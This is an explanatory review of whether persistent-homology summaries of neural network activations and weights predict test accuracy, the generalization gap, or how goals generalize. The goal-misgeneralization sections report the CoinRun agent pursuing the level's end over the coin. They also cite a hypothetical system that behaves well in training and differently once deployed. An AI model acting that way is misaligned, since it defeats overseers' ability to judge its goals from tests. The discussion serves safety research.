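# Can topological summaries of learned representations predict how goals generalize out of distribution?

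## What is a topological summary, and what does it mean for a goal to generalize?

Topological data analysis is a branch of applied mathematics that describes the shape of data, including how many separate clumps a set of points forms, whether the points surround a hole, and at what distance scale such features appear. Researchers have applied its best-known tool, persistent homology, to artificial neural networks, the layered mathematical functions behind most current AI systems. They hope that the shape of a network's internal activity is related to how the network will perform on new data.

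A neural network consists of units arranged in layers. When the network processes an input, such as an image, each unit takes a numerical value, its activation, which depends on the values in the previous layer. Training adjusts the weights, the numbers that control these computations, until the outputs fit a set of examples. A network may have billions of weights, and nobody can tell by looking at them what it will do in an unfamiliar situation. A topological summary compresses some part of the network, such as its activations, into one or a few numbers. Some studies report that these numbers predict accuracy on new data, but others report that this relationship disappears after controlling for training settings such as learning rate or depth.

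An AI system can remain fully competent in a new situation yet pursue a goal its designers did not intend. AI safety researchers call this failure goal misgeneralization. Whether a topological summary could predict it is a harder question than whether one can predict accuracy, and most of the evidence concerns accuracy. Distinguishing the two questions requires some definitions, starting with the mathematical ones.

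### From a set of points to a persistence diagram

A point cloud is a finite set of points with a distance between every pair. To build its Vietoris–Rips complex at scale t, we join every two points whose distance is at most t. Wherever three points are all joined to one another, we fill in the triangle; wherever four are, we fill in the solid tetrahedron; and so on for larger groups. *Persistence stability for geometric complexes* (Chazal, de Silva and Oudot, 2012) defines the complex as the collection of all finite groups of points whose diameter (the largest distance within the group) is at most t.

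Homology is the part of topology that counts holes. In dimension zero, written H0, it counts connected pieces, or clusters. In dimension one, H1, it counts unfilled loops, and in dimension two it counts enclosed voids. The survey *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera, 2023) gives the exact algebraic definition. For H1, a cycle is a chain of edges with no loose ends. It counts as a hole only if it is not the boundary of any collection of filled triangles, and two cycles that differ by such a boundary count as the same hole.

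Any single choice of t is arbitrary. At t = 0 every point is its own cluster, and at a large enough t all the points are connected and no holes remain. Persistent homology avoids this choice by increasing t from zero and tracking each feature from the scale at which it appears, its birth, to the scale at which it disappears, its death. This is possible because a triangle that is present at one scale is present at every larger scale. A cluster dies when it merges with another, and a loop dies when triangles fill it. The persistence diagram plots each feature as a point, with birth on the horizontal axis and death on the vertical. A barcode shows the same information as a stack of bars running from birth to death. Features close to the diagonal line, where birth equals death, are short-lived, and practitioners usually treat them as noise.

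### The unit square by hand

The four corners of a square with sides of length 1 have six distances between them. Four are sides, of length 1, and two are diagonals, of length √2 (about 1.414).

At t = 0 there are four clusters. All four sides of the square enter at t = 1. If we add them one at a time, each of the first three joins two separate clusters, so three clusters die at t = 1 and one survives forever. The fourth side connects two corners that are already in the same cluster, so it creates a loop at t = 1. The loop lasts until t = √2, when both diagonals enter, every three corners form a triangle, and the triangles fill the square. The diagram therefore has three copies of the point (0, 1) and one cluster that never dies in H0, and the single point (1, √2) in H1.

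Several common summaries can be calculated from a diagram with simple arithmetic. *Computing the Testing Error without a Testing Set* (Corneanu, Madadi and colleagues, 2020) uses two averages over a diagram's features. "Life" is the mean of death minus birth, and "midlife" is the mean of the halfway point between birth and death. The square's one loop has a life of √2 − 1 ≈ 0.414 and a midlife of (1 + √2)/2 ≈ 1.207. Total persistence is the sum of the finite lifetimes, which is 3 for the clusters.

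Persistent entropy measures how evenly the lifetimes are spread. *Persistent Entropy for Separating Topological Features from Noise in Vietoris-Rips Complexes* (Atienza, Gonzalez-Diaz and Rucco, 2017) divides each lifetime by the total to get a share p, then computes −Σ p log p, the Shannon entropy of the shares. The square's three finite clusters have shares of one third each, so their entropy is log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. This is the maximum for three bars, because the entropy of n bars lies between 0 and log n and reaches log n only when all the bars have equal length. If one corner were pulled away so that the lifetimes became 1, 1 and 4, the entropy would fall to about 1.25 bits.

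These summaries respond differently to changes in size. Enlarging the square tenfold raises its life to 4.14 and its midlife to 12.07 but leaves its entropy unchanged. Sensitivity to size can mislead in applied work. *Does Data Complexity Predict Quantum Advantage?* (2025) describes a topological measure of datasets that was inspected after a null result and found to be total persistence in raw length units, so it mostly tracked how large each point cloud was. Clusters accounted for 50.7% to 99.6% of the measure across the datasets, with a median near 90%. The program also stopped raising the threshold too early, and it returned a loop persistence of zero for a perfect circle.

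It is also easy to misread the units, because some papers measure scale by the radius of a ball around each point instead of by the distance between points. Two balls touch when their radius is half the distance between their centers, so each cluster dies at half the value, as *Topological Residual Asymmetry for Bivariate Causal Direction* (2026) notes. The square's clusters would then die at 0.5.

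### Clusters and the minimum spanning tree

H0 can be described using a minimum spanning tree, which is a network of edges that connects every point in a set, with no cycles and the least possible total length. Kruskal's algorithm builds one by going through all pairs of points from closest to farthest and adding an edge only if it joins two pieces that are still separate.

This is what happened with the sides of the square. Each accepted edge merges two clusters, and one of them dies. So for n points, the n − 1 finite H0 deaths are exactly the edge lengths of the minimum spanning tree. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) proves the match edge by edge while comparing learned representations, but *A fractal dimension for measures via persistent homology* (2018) already treats it as well known. The same numbers are also the merge heights of single-linkage clustering,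 a standard statistical method, as *Persistence landscape velocity* (2026) points out.

Total H0 persistence can therefore be computed without homology, by adding up the edge lengths of a minimum spanning tree. It is as much a geometric measure of size or spread as a topological one. When a study finds that an H0 quantity predicts something about a network, the average distance between neighbouring points might have predicted it equally well. H0 also leaves out much of the points' shape. Four points in a row at spacing 1 produce the same three deaths as the square, and only H1, which records the square's loop, distinguishes them.

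Researchers also use the persistent homology dimension to study training runs. It estimates a fractal dimension from how total persistence grows as the number of sampled points increases. For bounded sets, it equals a dimension defined from minimum spanning trees, according to *Topological Generalization Bounds for Discrete-Time Stochastic Optimization Algorithms* (2024).

### Comparing two diagrams

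Comparing the topology of two networks requires a distance between their diagrams, usually a Wasserstein distance. To compute it, features of one diagram are paired with features of the other, and the distance between paired features is the larger of the change in birth and the change in death. A feature can also be matched to the diagonal, which amounts to shrinking its lifetime to zero and adds half that lifetime to the total. The 1-Wasserstein distance is the smallest possible total over all pairings. Versions with a higher index raise each term to a power before adding, which gives large differences more influence. In the limit, only the largest difference counts, and the result is called the bottleneck distance.

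Stretching the square into a rectangle with sides 1 and 1.1 changes the cluster deaths to 1, 1 and 1.1, and the loop now runs from 1.1 to 1.487. The optimal pairing matches the old loop with the new one at a distance of 0.1, the larger of the changes in its birth and death. One cluster also moves by 0.1. The bottleneck distance between the old and new diagrams is therefore 0.1, and the 1-Wasserstein distance, counting clusters and loops together, is 0.2.

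The stability theorem is the main reason to trust such comparisons, because it guarantees that a small change to the data makes at most a small change to the diagram. In the form due to Chazal and his collaborators, if the points of two clouds can be paired so that no distance changes by more than some amount, then the bottleneck distance between their diagrams is at most that amount. In the rectangle, no distance changed by more than 0.1 and the diagram moved by exactly 0.1, so the bound cannot be improved in general. *Through the Grapevine* (2025) restates a related theorem for functions instead of point clouds. If two functions on the same space never differ by more than some amount, then the diagrams produced by raising a threshold on their values also differ by at most that amount.

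The guarantee is weaker than applied papers sometimes make it sound. It bounds the bottleneck distance, which reflects only the single worst feature, whereas most summaries add up or average over all features. Skraba and Turner (2020), in *Wasserstein Stability for Persistence Diagrams*, complain that the older theorem for Wasserstein distances is among the "most misunderstood and miscited" in the field, and that papers apply it to high-dimensional data and Vietoris–Rips complexes that it does not cover. They prove a bound for clusters that does not worsen as the number of points grows, but they give counterexamples to any such bound for loops in three or more dimensions. Their fallback bound, which covers holes of all dimensions together in clouds of fewer than M points, includes a factor of 2 to the power M², which is already 2¹⁰⁰ when M = 10. Clouds of activations have thousands of points,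 often in hundreds of dimensions.

The average lifetime can change sharply when the diagram barely changes. Suppose that a tiny loop of lifetime 0.002 appears beside the square's loop of 0.414. The diagram moves by only 0.001, but the average lifetime roughly halves, to 0.208. Persistent entropy handles this case better, because a bar with a negligible share of the total lifetime adds almost nothing to the sum. Atienza and colleagues prove that persistent entropy varies continuously with the diagram, although how close two diagrams must be depends on the number of bars. A paper that appeals to the stability of persistent homology therefore still has to show that its particular summary is stable. Even then, stability is only a kind of reliability, and a stable summary can be irrelevant to what a network does next.

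### What counts as a point in a network

To apply the method to a neural network, a researcher has to decide what the points are and how to measure the distance between them, and studies make very different choices. Ballester and colleagues sort the literature into work on network architecture, on input and output spaces, on internal representations and activations, and on training dynamics and loss functions. The largest number of papers are on activations. Five kinds of object matter most for prediction.

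| Object | What plays the part of a point | What the threshold runs over |
|---|---|---|
| Units | One unit of the network | Dissimilarity between two units' activations across many inputs |
| Inputs | One input, placed according to the activations it produces | Distance between those activations |
| Weights | One unit, with its connections as edges | Connection strength, often from the strongest down |
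| Training path | All the weights at one step of training | Distance between the weights at two steps |
| Loss surface | One possible setting of the weights | The loss, a measure of how wrong the outputs are |

The first row gives a functional graph, in which two units are close together if their activations are strongly correlated, whether or not there is a connection between them. The last row uses all weight settings whose loss is below a rising threshold, rather than a finite cloud of points. Each cluster is a separate valley in the loss landscape, and it dies when the threshold is high enough to join it to a deeper valley.

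A loop among units and a loop among inputs share only the mathematics. In a loop among units, each unit correlates with its neighbours and not with the units opposite. A loop among inputs might come from photographs of an object turning through a full circle. A finding about one kind of loop is therefore no evidence about the other, even when papers report both as "H1 persistence".

### Three targets of prediction

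Suppose now that some summary does predict how a network generalizes. There are at least three things that this could mean.

"Generalize" could refer to the generalization gap, which is training accuracy minus test accuracy when both sets of examples come from the same source. A classifier that gets 98% of its training images right and 91% of fresh images from the same collection has a gap of seven percentage points. Corneanu and colleagues estimate this gap as a weighted sum of life and midlife plus a constant. They want to avoid relying on a test set, because developers who keep adjusting a network until it does well on a visible test set end up fitting that set, and a hidden one is expensive to maintain.

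It could also mean out-of-distribution accuracy, which is accuracy on data from a different source, such as photographs from other cameras or satellite images from later years. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found that across many models, settings and types of shift, accuracy on the new distribution correlates strongly with ordinary test accuracy. The correlation is weaker in some cases, including certain synthetic corruptions of CIFAR-10 images and a set of tissue slides. Where it holds, one can predict a model's accuracy under the shift from its ordinary accuracy and the fitted line (*Data Curation Matters*, 2025). Fitting the line requires labelled data from the new distribution. Still, a topological summary that predicts accuracy under a shift adds little unless it predicts it better than ordinary test accuracy does.

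The remaining target is which goal the system pursues when conditions change. This differs in kind from accuracy, and for many networks it is hard to state. If an image classifier calls a cow on a beach a camel, it is unclear whether it failed at the right task or succeeded at another one, such as classifying backgrounds. The distinction is clearer in reinforcement learning, where an agent takes actions in an environment and training reinforces actions that lead to reward. There, one can separate what the agent knows about how the environment works from what it is trying to bring about.

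In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) define goal misgeneralization as a failure that occurs when conditions change after training. The agent still acts capably but earns little of the reward it was trained on, the intended objective, apparently because it is optimizing a different one, which they call its behavioural objective. In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent does nothing sensible at all.

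They define "appearing to optimize" by comparing two explanations of the agent's behaviour. One averages over goal-seekers with various goals. The other averages over "devices", mechanical rules that turn each observation into an action without any goal. If reward is low and the goal-seeking explanation makes the observed behaviour more probable, the case counts as goal misgeneralization. They tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with scripted paths. The probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for a path that headed efficiently to the goal's former location, and 0.07 for one that wandered at random until it stumbled on a memorized route. They concede that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments, so in practice attributing a goal to an agent depends on well-chosen experiments.

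### The CoinRun agent

CoinRun is a simple video game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles. It earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In the training levels of Langosco and colleagues, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. After training on 100,000 such levels, the agent reached the coin reliably. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent dodged obstacles just as well as before, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

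The reward was correct, since the agent received it only for collecting the coin. This distinguishes the case from specification gaming, in which a system exploits a flaw in the objective its designer wrote. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) stress in *Goal Misgeneralization* that an undesired goal can arise even when the specification is correct. In the training levels, "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" called for the same actions, so the reward could not favour one over the other. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) observes that misspecification and misgeneralization can also occur together, when an imperfectly specified goal generalizes badly.

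The three targets lead to different conclusions about this agent. It does well on new levels from the training generator, where the coin is at the end as usual, so its generalization gap is close to zero. Even a summary that predicted this gap perfectly would therefore give no sign of a problem. Average reward on levels with randomly placed coins does show that something has gone wrong, but an agent that falls into the first pit earns nothing, just like one that reaches the end without the coin, so the average can't distinguish the two failures. The experimenters therefore recorded separately how often an agent died or got stuck and how often it missed the coin but still reached the end. They also calculated how often an agent that ignored the coin would hit it by accident. The trained agent missed the coin somewhat less often than such an agent would, so the coin still had some influence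 on its behavior.

In a follow-up, the agent's policy and critic turned out to have learned different stand-ins for the coin, despite being built on shared layers. The policy picks the actions, and the critic estimates how much reward lies ahead and guides the policy's training. The critic's estimates were highest near the end of a level, and across 950 images the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. This could mean that the agent's real target was the end wall, so the experimenters made the wall permeable. If the policy had been targeting the wall, it should have stopped there. It went through and kept moving right in all 114 cases in which it got that far, while the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall. Any attempt to predict this agent's goal from its activations therefore has to specify whether "goal" refers to the policy's target or the critic's.

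The two failures also have different consequences. An incompetent agent causes accidents, but Langosco and colleagues argue that a competent agent with the wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes. Making an agent more competent may even make the second failure worse. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, imagine a system that plans with two learned components, a model of how the world responds to its actions and a model of how good each outcome is. If the second model is systematically biased, improving the first makes the system better at getting the wrong thing. Raising accuracy under a shift would then not fix the problem, and a reader might take a topological summary that predicts higher accuracy as good news when it points to a worse outcome.

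### Why the warning should come before the new situation

In CoinRun, the experimenters could easily test whether the agent was pursuing the coin or the end of the level by moving the coin. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour, and higher percentages helped more. But both the test and the change to training depended on knowing that the coin lay at the end of every training level. In a complicated environment, many features correlate with reward, and nobody has a list of them.

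*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows that goal misgeneralization can occur even when training approximately maximizes average reward. If the intended goal and a proxy goal call for different behavior only in rare situations, an agent that pursues the proxy loses almost no reward on average. In theory, training rules out this failure if it instead minimizes the agent's largest shortfall from the best achievable reward in any situation. Existing methods for training on this objective did better in the study's grid worlds, but they didn't always find the solution the theory requires.

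Waiting for a capable system to fail is a poor substitute for predicting how its goals will generalize, because the first sign of failure may be the damage itself. Ngo and colleagues add that new behaviours can emerge in larger networks with little warning. They also describe a system that can tell training from deployment and has long-term goals of its own. Such a system would have reason to behave well in training and differently afterwards, so good behaviour in tests would be weak evidence about its goals.

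Suppose one CoinRun agent has learned to seek coins and another has learned to run right, but both play every ordinary level in the same way. Watching them on those levels can't tell them apart, which is why there is interest in looking inside. Any evidence that could distinguish them before the coin moves would have to be in their weights, activations, or training history. The procedure of Corneanu and colleagues could be run at that stage, since it needs only training data and the activations that the data produce. However, it is designed to predict the generalization gap, which is the same for both agents.

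## Do topological summaries of activations and weights predict test accuracy?

Most attempts to predict a network's accuracy from the topology of its activations or weights date from 2018 to 2024, with a few follow-ups in 2025 and 2026. All of them measured accuracy, loss or some other sign of training progress, and none measured a goal. The best-known positive results concern the generalization gap, which is the easiest of the three targets to measure.

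### From correlated units to a predicted gap

Corneanu and colleagues designed their 2020 method for image-recognition networks. It has six steps:

1. Run the training images through the trained network and record each unit's activation for every image. In a convolutional layer, where small filters slide across the image, each filter counts as one unit and its activation is its average output.
2. Calculate the correlation between every pair of units across the images. This gives the functional graph.
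3. Raise the distance threshold from zero and record when loops among the units appear and disappear.
4. Average over the loops to obtain life, λ, and midlife, μ.
5. Estimate the gap as c₁λ + c₂μ + c₃, where the three constants come from a linear regression on networks with known gaps.
6. Subtract the estimated gap from the training accuracy.

Suppose four units form a ring, and each has a correlation of 0.6 with its two neighbours and 0.3 with the unit opposite. If distance is one minus correlation, neighbours are 0.4 apart and opposite units are 0.7 apart. A loop appears at 0.4 and disappears at 0.7, so its life is 0.3 and its midlife is 0.55. The formula in the 2020 paper uses correlation as the distance, which would put the most similar units farthest apart. However, the accompanying text makes clear that highly correlated units should connect first. Later work uses one minus the absolute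 value of the correlation, so units whose activations always move in opposite directions also count as close.

The regression in step 5 needs networks whose test accuracy is already known. Once a test set has been used to fit the constants, the method can predict the accuracy of new networks without one. Gutiérrez-Fandiño, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2021) raised this dependence on a test set as an objection in *Persistent Homology Captures the Generalization of Neural Networks Without A Validation Set*, and added that the errors were too large for practical use.

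### How large the errors were

Corneanu and colleagues tested six network designs on object recognition, from one with two convolutional layers to the standard classifiers VGG16 and ResNet18. To vary the gap, they trained with three learning rates and on 100%, 50% or 30% of the training data. They reported only runs that scored above 50% and left out extreme gaps. The gap's average correlation was −0.76 with life and 0.82 with midlife. In networks that overfitted less, loops lasted longer and formed at smaller distances.

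With one sample at a time left out of the regression, the estimates of object-recognition accuracy were off by 8.45 percentage points on average. The error was 4.92 points for ResNet18 and 15.26 for AlexNet, an older classifier. Errors were smaller on two other tasks, at 5.52 points for recognizing facial muscle movements and 4.60 for labelling every pixel of a scene, though performance on these tasks was measured on different scales.

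Corneanu and colleagues say this is as accurate as testing on labelled data, which is hard to accept for object recognition. If a classifier's true accuracy is 80%, testing it on 15 randomly chosen labelled images estimates that accuracy with an average error of about 8 points, so a developer who can label 15 images can do as well without topology.

A harder test is to fit the line on some datasets and apply it to another. The average errors for object recognition, in percentage points, were as follows.

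| Dataset left out of the fit | Two-layer network | Four-layer network | VGG16 | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 10.9 | 10.7 | 8.0 | 11.1 |
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 9.6 | 5.2 | 9.4 | 5.7 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 4.8 | 22.5 | 10.9 | 6.7 |
| ImageNet subset (200 kinds of object) | 8.3 | 21.8 | 13.5 | 9.5 |

On facial movements, the errors were between 3.1 and 7.5 points. Transfer between datasets works tolerably for some networks and badly for others, and the results don't explain why the four-layer network does so much worse on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. The experiments never left a whole architecture out of the fit, so they don't show whether constants fitted to VGG16 would work for ResNet18.

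The tables also lack the simplest baseline, which is to guess the average gap every time. Without it, we can't tell whether an error of 8 points is good, because that depends on how widely the gaps varied. The experimenters produced that variation by changing the learning rate and the amount of data, so life and midlife may only reflect those settings.

### 150 networks from a competition

*Predicting the generalization gap in neural networks using topological data analysis* (Ballester, Arnal Clemente and colleagues, 2024) avoided some of these problems by using networks that other people had trained. Three of the researchers behind the 2020 method also worked on this paper. The networks came from Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning (PGDL), a competition at the 2020 NeurIPS machine learning conference. The organizers supplied eight collections of trained networks, called tasks, and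 entrants proposed measures to predict how well each network would generalize. Ballester and colleagues used the two tasks that were public from the start.

Task 1 has 96 VGG-like networks trained on CIFAR-10. They differ in depth, width, batch size (the number of images per training step) and two common methods of reducing overfitting: dropout, which switches off random units during training, and weight decay, which keeps weights small. Task 2 has 54 networks trained on SVHN, with six, nine or twelve convolutional layers and varying dropout, weight decay and batch size.

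For each network, the team recorded activations on 2,000 training images, drew 20 samples of 3,000 units, and computed persistence diagrams for clusters and for loops from each sample. They combined the resulting summaries by resampling them 1,000 times. They then fitted a linear regression on half of the networks to predict the gap from the summaries, tested it on the other half, and repeated this with the halves swapped. They did this for five random splits.

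They scored the predictions with R², the share of the variation in the gap that the predictions account for. Perfect predictions score 1, and guessing the average gap every time scores 0, which gives a baseline that the 2020 results lacked. R² can fall below 0 on networks that weren't used to fit the regression, if the predictions are worse than guessing the average. They also fitted the same kind of regression to the measures of the competition's three winners.

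| Measure | Task 1 (CIFAR-10) | Task 2 (SVHN) |
|---|---|---|
| Always Generalize | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Interpex | −0.05 | 0.95 |
| BrAIn | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Best topological summaries | 0.56 | 0.93 |

Always Generalize measures how robust a network is to altered copies of its data. Interpex measures how consistent its internal representations are, and BrAIn uses properties of a graph built from those representations. The topological summaries came second on both tasks. On Task 1 they were significantly better than Interpex and significantly worse than Always Generalize, and the difference from BrAIn could easily be due to chance. On Task 2 the best summary, which used only loops, significantly outperformed Always Generalize and BrAIn but did not differ significantly from Interpex.

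These results are much stronger evidence than the 2020 errors, but they slightly overstate how well topology predicts accuracy. Ballester and colleagues tried eleven combinations of summaries, each with clusters, loops or both, and the comparison uses the best of these 33 for each task. Each rival method had only one entry. The best on Task 1 used the average and standard deviation of births and deaths, together with their squares, for clusters and loops. Without the squares and the clusters, the score fell from 0.56 to 0.37. Choosing the best of 33 on the same networks that supply the final score raises that score somewhat, especially on Task 1, where R² had a standard deviation of 0.13 across splits.

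### Depth, and the value of short-lived features

When Ballester and colleagues plotted the gap against the average death and the spread of deaths, the networks formed neat clusters by depth. The clusters matched the number of convolutional blocks in Task 1 and the number of convolutional layers in Task 2. Ballester and colleagues present this as a sign that the summaries capture something meaningful, and note that depth strongly influences the gap.

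The clustering also suggests that the 0.93 may largely reflect depth. If depth largely determines the gap and the summaries reveal depth, the summaries will predict the gap even if they contain nothing else of use. Depth would then be a confounder, and it can be read off the network's design without computing a persistence diagram. A regression on depth alone would show how much of the 0.93 remains to be explained, but the published comparison does not include one. The paper does report that among networks of equal depth, a higher average death and a smaller spread still go with a smaller gap. That would mean the summaries contain useful information beyond depth, but the claim rests on inspecting the plots, without a separate R² for each depth.

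Averages and standard deviations over the whole diagram predicted the gap better than the ten longest lifetimes or persistent entropy did. This goes against the usual practice of treating short-lived features as noise, and it also weakens the case that topology is responsible. Cluster deaths are spanning-tree edge lengths, so here their average mainly reflects how strongly each unit correlates with the units most similar to it. The average over thousands of short-lived loops may depend on much the same thing, and the comparison has no geometric control, such as the average correlation between units.

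Ballester and colleagues' explanation is that weakly correlated units have learned different features, which gives the network more expressive power and should help it generalize. In follow-up experiments, they and others added a training penalty that reduced the strongest correlations between units, and they report smaller generalization gaps than with several common methods against overfitting. This is better evidence of a causal link than a correlation across trained networks, but it supports a link between generalization and correlations between units, which may have nothing to do with holes.

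The 2020 results only partly fit this explanation, because the networks that overfitted less formed loops at smaller distances, among more strongly correlated units. The two findings are compatible if networks that generalize well have loops that form at small distances and disappear at large ones, so that neighbours on a loop are similar and units across it are different. But a general rule that lower correlation means better generalization doesn't predict that loops form at small distances.

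### What the computation costs and what sampling leaves out

Ballester and colleagues sampled 3,000 units because the running time of persistent homology grows very quickly with the number of units. Finding clusters is relatively fast, taking time roughly proportional to the number of pairs of units. Finding loops also requires checking every triangle that might fill them, and 3,000 units have about 4.5 billion possible triangles. The standard algorithm's worst-case running time is proportional to the cube of the number of simplices (the points, edges and triangles), so doubling the number of units multiplies the triangles by eight and the worst-case running time by about 500.

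In practice, the computation takes far less time than the worst case. Corneanu and colleagues needed five minutes and 15 seconds for VGG16 on one processor, counting each filter as one unit, and they give 10,000 units as a reasonable upper bound. Ballester and colleagues put the practical limit at a few thousand units. They note that this is less than 1% of the units in a modern network, which they call "a priori, a statistically insignificant sample size".

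Their remedy is to favour important units, scoring each unit by the number of sampled images on which it has the largest activation in the whole network. Most units score zero, and together they have only a 1-in-2,001 chance of supplying the first unit drawn. But 2,000 images can give at most 2,000 units a score above zero, so every sample of 3,000 units must include at least 1,000 that scored zero, which the procedure samples evenly. The high-scoring units will appear in nearly every sample, so agreement among a network's 20 diagrams is weak evidence that they represent the rest of the network.

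Sampling can also change the topology. Omitting units that lie on a loop may break it, and omitting units from the middle of a filled-in region may create a loop that the full network lacks. A random 1% sample also has about a 90% chance of containing none of a given group of ten units. This matters little for a property spread across the whole network, but it would matter a great deal for one that depended on only a few units, as a goal might.

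One way to avoid sampling is to leave out the triangles. *Functional connectomes of neural networks* (2024) uses persistent graph homology, which treats the functional graph as edges only. Loops then never fill in, and each edge either joins two clusters or closes a loop. Sorting the edges is enough to compute the summary, so the running time is proportional to n log n for n edges, according to *Functional Connectivity Graph Neural Networks* (2025). However, the loops carry less information. Of the 4,498,500 edges among 3,000 units, 2,999 belong to the spanning tree and the rest close loops. The list of loop values is therefore almost the complete list of correlations between pairs of units, and a histogram of those correlations would show nearly the same thing.

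Studies that treat inputs as points also have to sample. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) treats each prompt as a point and computes persistent homology on subsamples of 160 prompts out of 250.

### Neural persistence and the variance of weights

Weights are easier to work with than activations because analysing them requires no data. *Neural Persistence* (Rieck, Togninalli and colleagues, 2018) treats each layer as a graph in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer. It divides the absolute value of each weight by the largest absolute value in the network, so that all values lie between 0 and 1, and then adds connections from strongest to weakest. All units are present from the start, at strength 1, so when a connection of strength w merges two clusters, one of them ends with a lifetime of 1 − w.

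Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs. The first input connects to the outputs with strengths 1 and 0.5, and the second with strengths 0.8 and 0.1. Adding the connections from strongest to weakest, the first three each merge two clusters, and their lifetimes are 1 minus each strength, or 0, 0.2 and 0.5. The connection of strength 0.1 closes a loop, which the method ignores. Neural persistence is usually the square root of the sum of the squared lifetimes, here about 0.54. Rieck and colleagues divide this by the largest value possible for the layer and average over layers. Because the method ignores loops, the calculation requires little more than sorting the weights.

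On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, networks trained with dropout or with batch normalization (which rescales activations during training) had higher neural persistence than unmodified networks. Dropout had the larger effect, in line with its effect on test accuracy. Neural persistence was also used for early stopping, which ends training before a network starts to overfit. The usual method stops when performance on a validation set, labelled data set aside for this purpose, no longer improves. The alternative stops when neural persistence no longer rises. Across 625 combinations of settings on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, the alternative stopped half an epoch earlier on average (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and lost 0.08 percentage points of accuracy.

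Girrbach, Christensen and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing caveats of neural persistence with deep graph persistence*, proved bounds showing that neural persistence depends largely on each unit's strongest connections. The variance of the weights, and whether the large ones concentrate on a few units, therefore matter most. If most weights are small compared with the largest in the network, even a unit's strongest connection is weak, so clusters merge late and neural persistence is high.

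Shuffling the weights within each layer separates the two properties, because it keeps every value, and hence the variance, but destroys any pattern in how the large weights are distributed across units. In classifiers with a single layer, shuffling changed neural persistence considerably, so the pattern mattered. In networks with two to four layers, it generally had such an effect only in the first layer. In later layers the change was mostly below 0.02, about as much as retraining from a different random start produces, and it was not statistically significant for any combination of settings.

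For those later layers, neural persistence captures almost nothing about which units connect to which. It roughly measures the variance of the weights, which can be computed in one line of code. Across deep networks of similar size, it was nearly linear in the logarithm of the variance. Variance also worked about as well in practice. When used in place of neural persistence to decide when to stop training, it led to two more epochs on average and slightly higher test accuracy. It also distinguished networks trained with dropout or batch normalization about equally well.

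Rieck and colleagues tried a norm of all the weights (a measure of their overall size) as a control, but it never triggered early stopping. They took this as evidence that neural persistence captures something hidden among the weights. Girrbach and colleagues show that this was the wrong control. They also built a replacement for neural persistence that follows paths through the entire network and depends less on variance, but it was no better at early stopping. They conclude that assessing generalization, or even convergence, from weights alone remains difficult.

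A more basic problem with summaries of weights is that they can change when the network's output does not. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Doubling the weights into such a unit and its bias, then halving the weights out of it, leaves the network's output the same for every input. But the variance of the weights changes, and neural persistence generally changes too. Correlations between activations stay the same, because multiplying a unit's activations by a positive constant does not affect them. Functional graphs are therefore a sounder basis, in this respect, for predicting what a network does.

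### Following a single training run

A topological summary can also be useful for tracking a network's progress during training, even if it doesn't predict the gap. Gutiérrez-Fandiño and colleagues turned a network's weights into a directed graph after every training step and computed persistence diagrams for holes of up to three dimensions. They then measured the distance between each step's diagram and the previous one. When the diagram stops changing, they say the network has reached "homological convergence". They compared the running total of these distances with validation accuracy while varying layer size, number of classes, learning rate, dropout and the order of the training data.

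The average correlation was 0.89 on MNIST, and 0.82 and 0.84 for simple networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It was 0.62 on Reuters news articles. For convolutional networks, where the method covered only the final layers because it cannot handle convolutional layers, it was 0.42 on CIFAR-10 and 0.61 on CIFAR-100. The paper states that all the averages exceed 0.8, but its table contradicts this. The table also lists values identical to four decimal places for two distance measures, which suggests a copying error.

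Even the high correlations are less impressive than they look. A running total of distances can only go up, and validation accuracy also goes up during most of a successful run. Any two curves that rise quickly and then level off will correlate strongly. An obvious control would be the total distance that the weights themselves have moved, which would need almost no computation. The topological version took about seven days on a machine with 1.5 terabytes of memory, even for small networks and datasets. Low correlations occurred mainly at extreme settings where the network failed to learn, so the method may at least help to detect failed training. The paper explicitly does not offer a predictive model of validation accuracy.

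*Data-Efficient Neural Training with Dynamic Connectomes* (2025) also studies early stopping, but uses functional graphs. It tracks the persistent homology of correlations between activations during training to decide when to stop, without a validation set. On image-classification benchmarks, its accuracy was comparable to or better than that of stopping based on validation data, particularly when training data was scarce. Part of the advantage in such cases could come from training on data that would otherwise be held out for validation. A stopping rule based on a non-topological measure of the same activations would have that advantage too.

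### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Simple controls have since become somewhat more common. *Topological Signatures of ReLU Neural Network Activation Patterns* (2025) studies how a ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into cells, computing a linear function within each. The number of topological features among these cells correlated with training loss, but so did the number of cells. Training loss is also easier to predict than test accuracy, because it involves no new data.

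Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026), in *Topological Neural Collapse*, found an artefact that could affect any study based on functional graphs. They built a separate graph for each class of image and found that the distances between the classes' persistence diagrams grew late in training. But between 24% and 56% of the units in the last layer had stopped responding to some classes while remaining active for others, and these dead units inflated the distances. The increase remained after a correction, so the effect was partly real. Ballester and colleagues had found that diagrams for single classes mostly resembled the diagram for all classes together, but they studied different networks and did not look for late changes of this kind.

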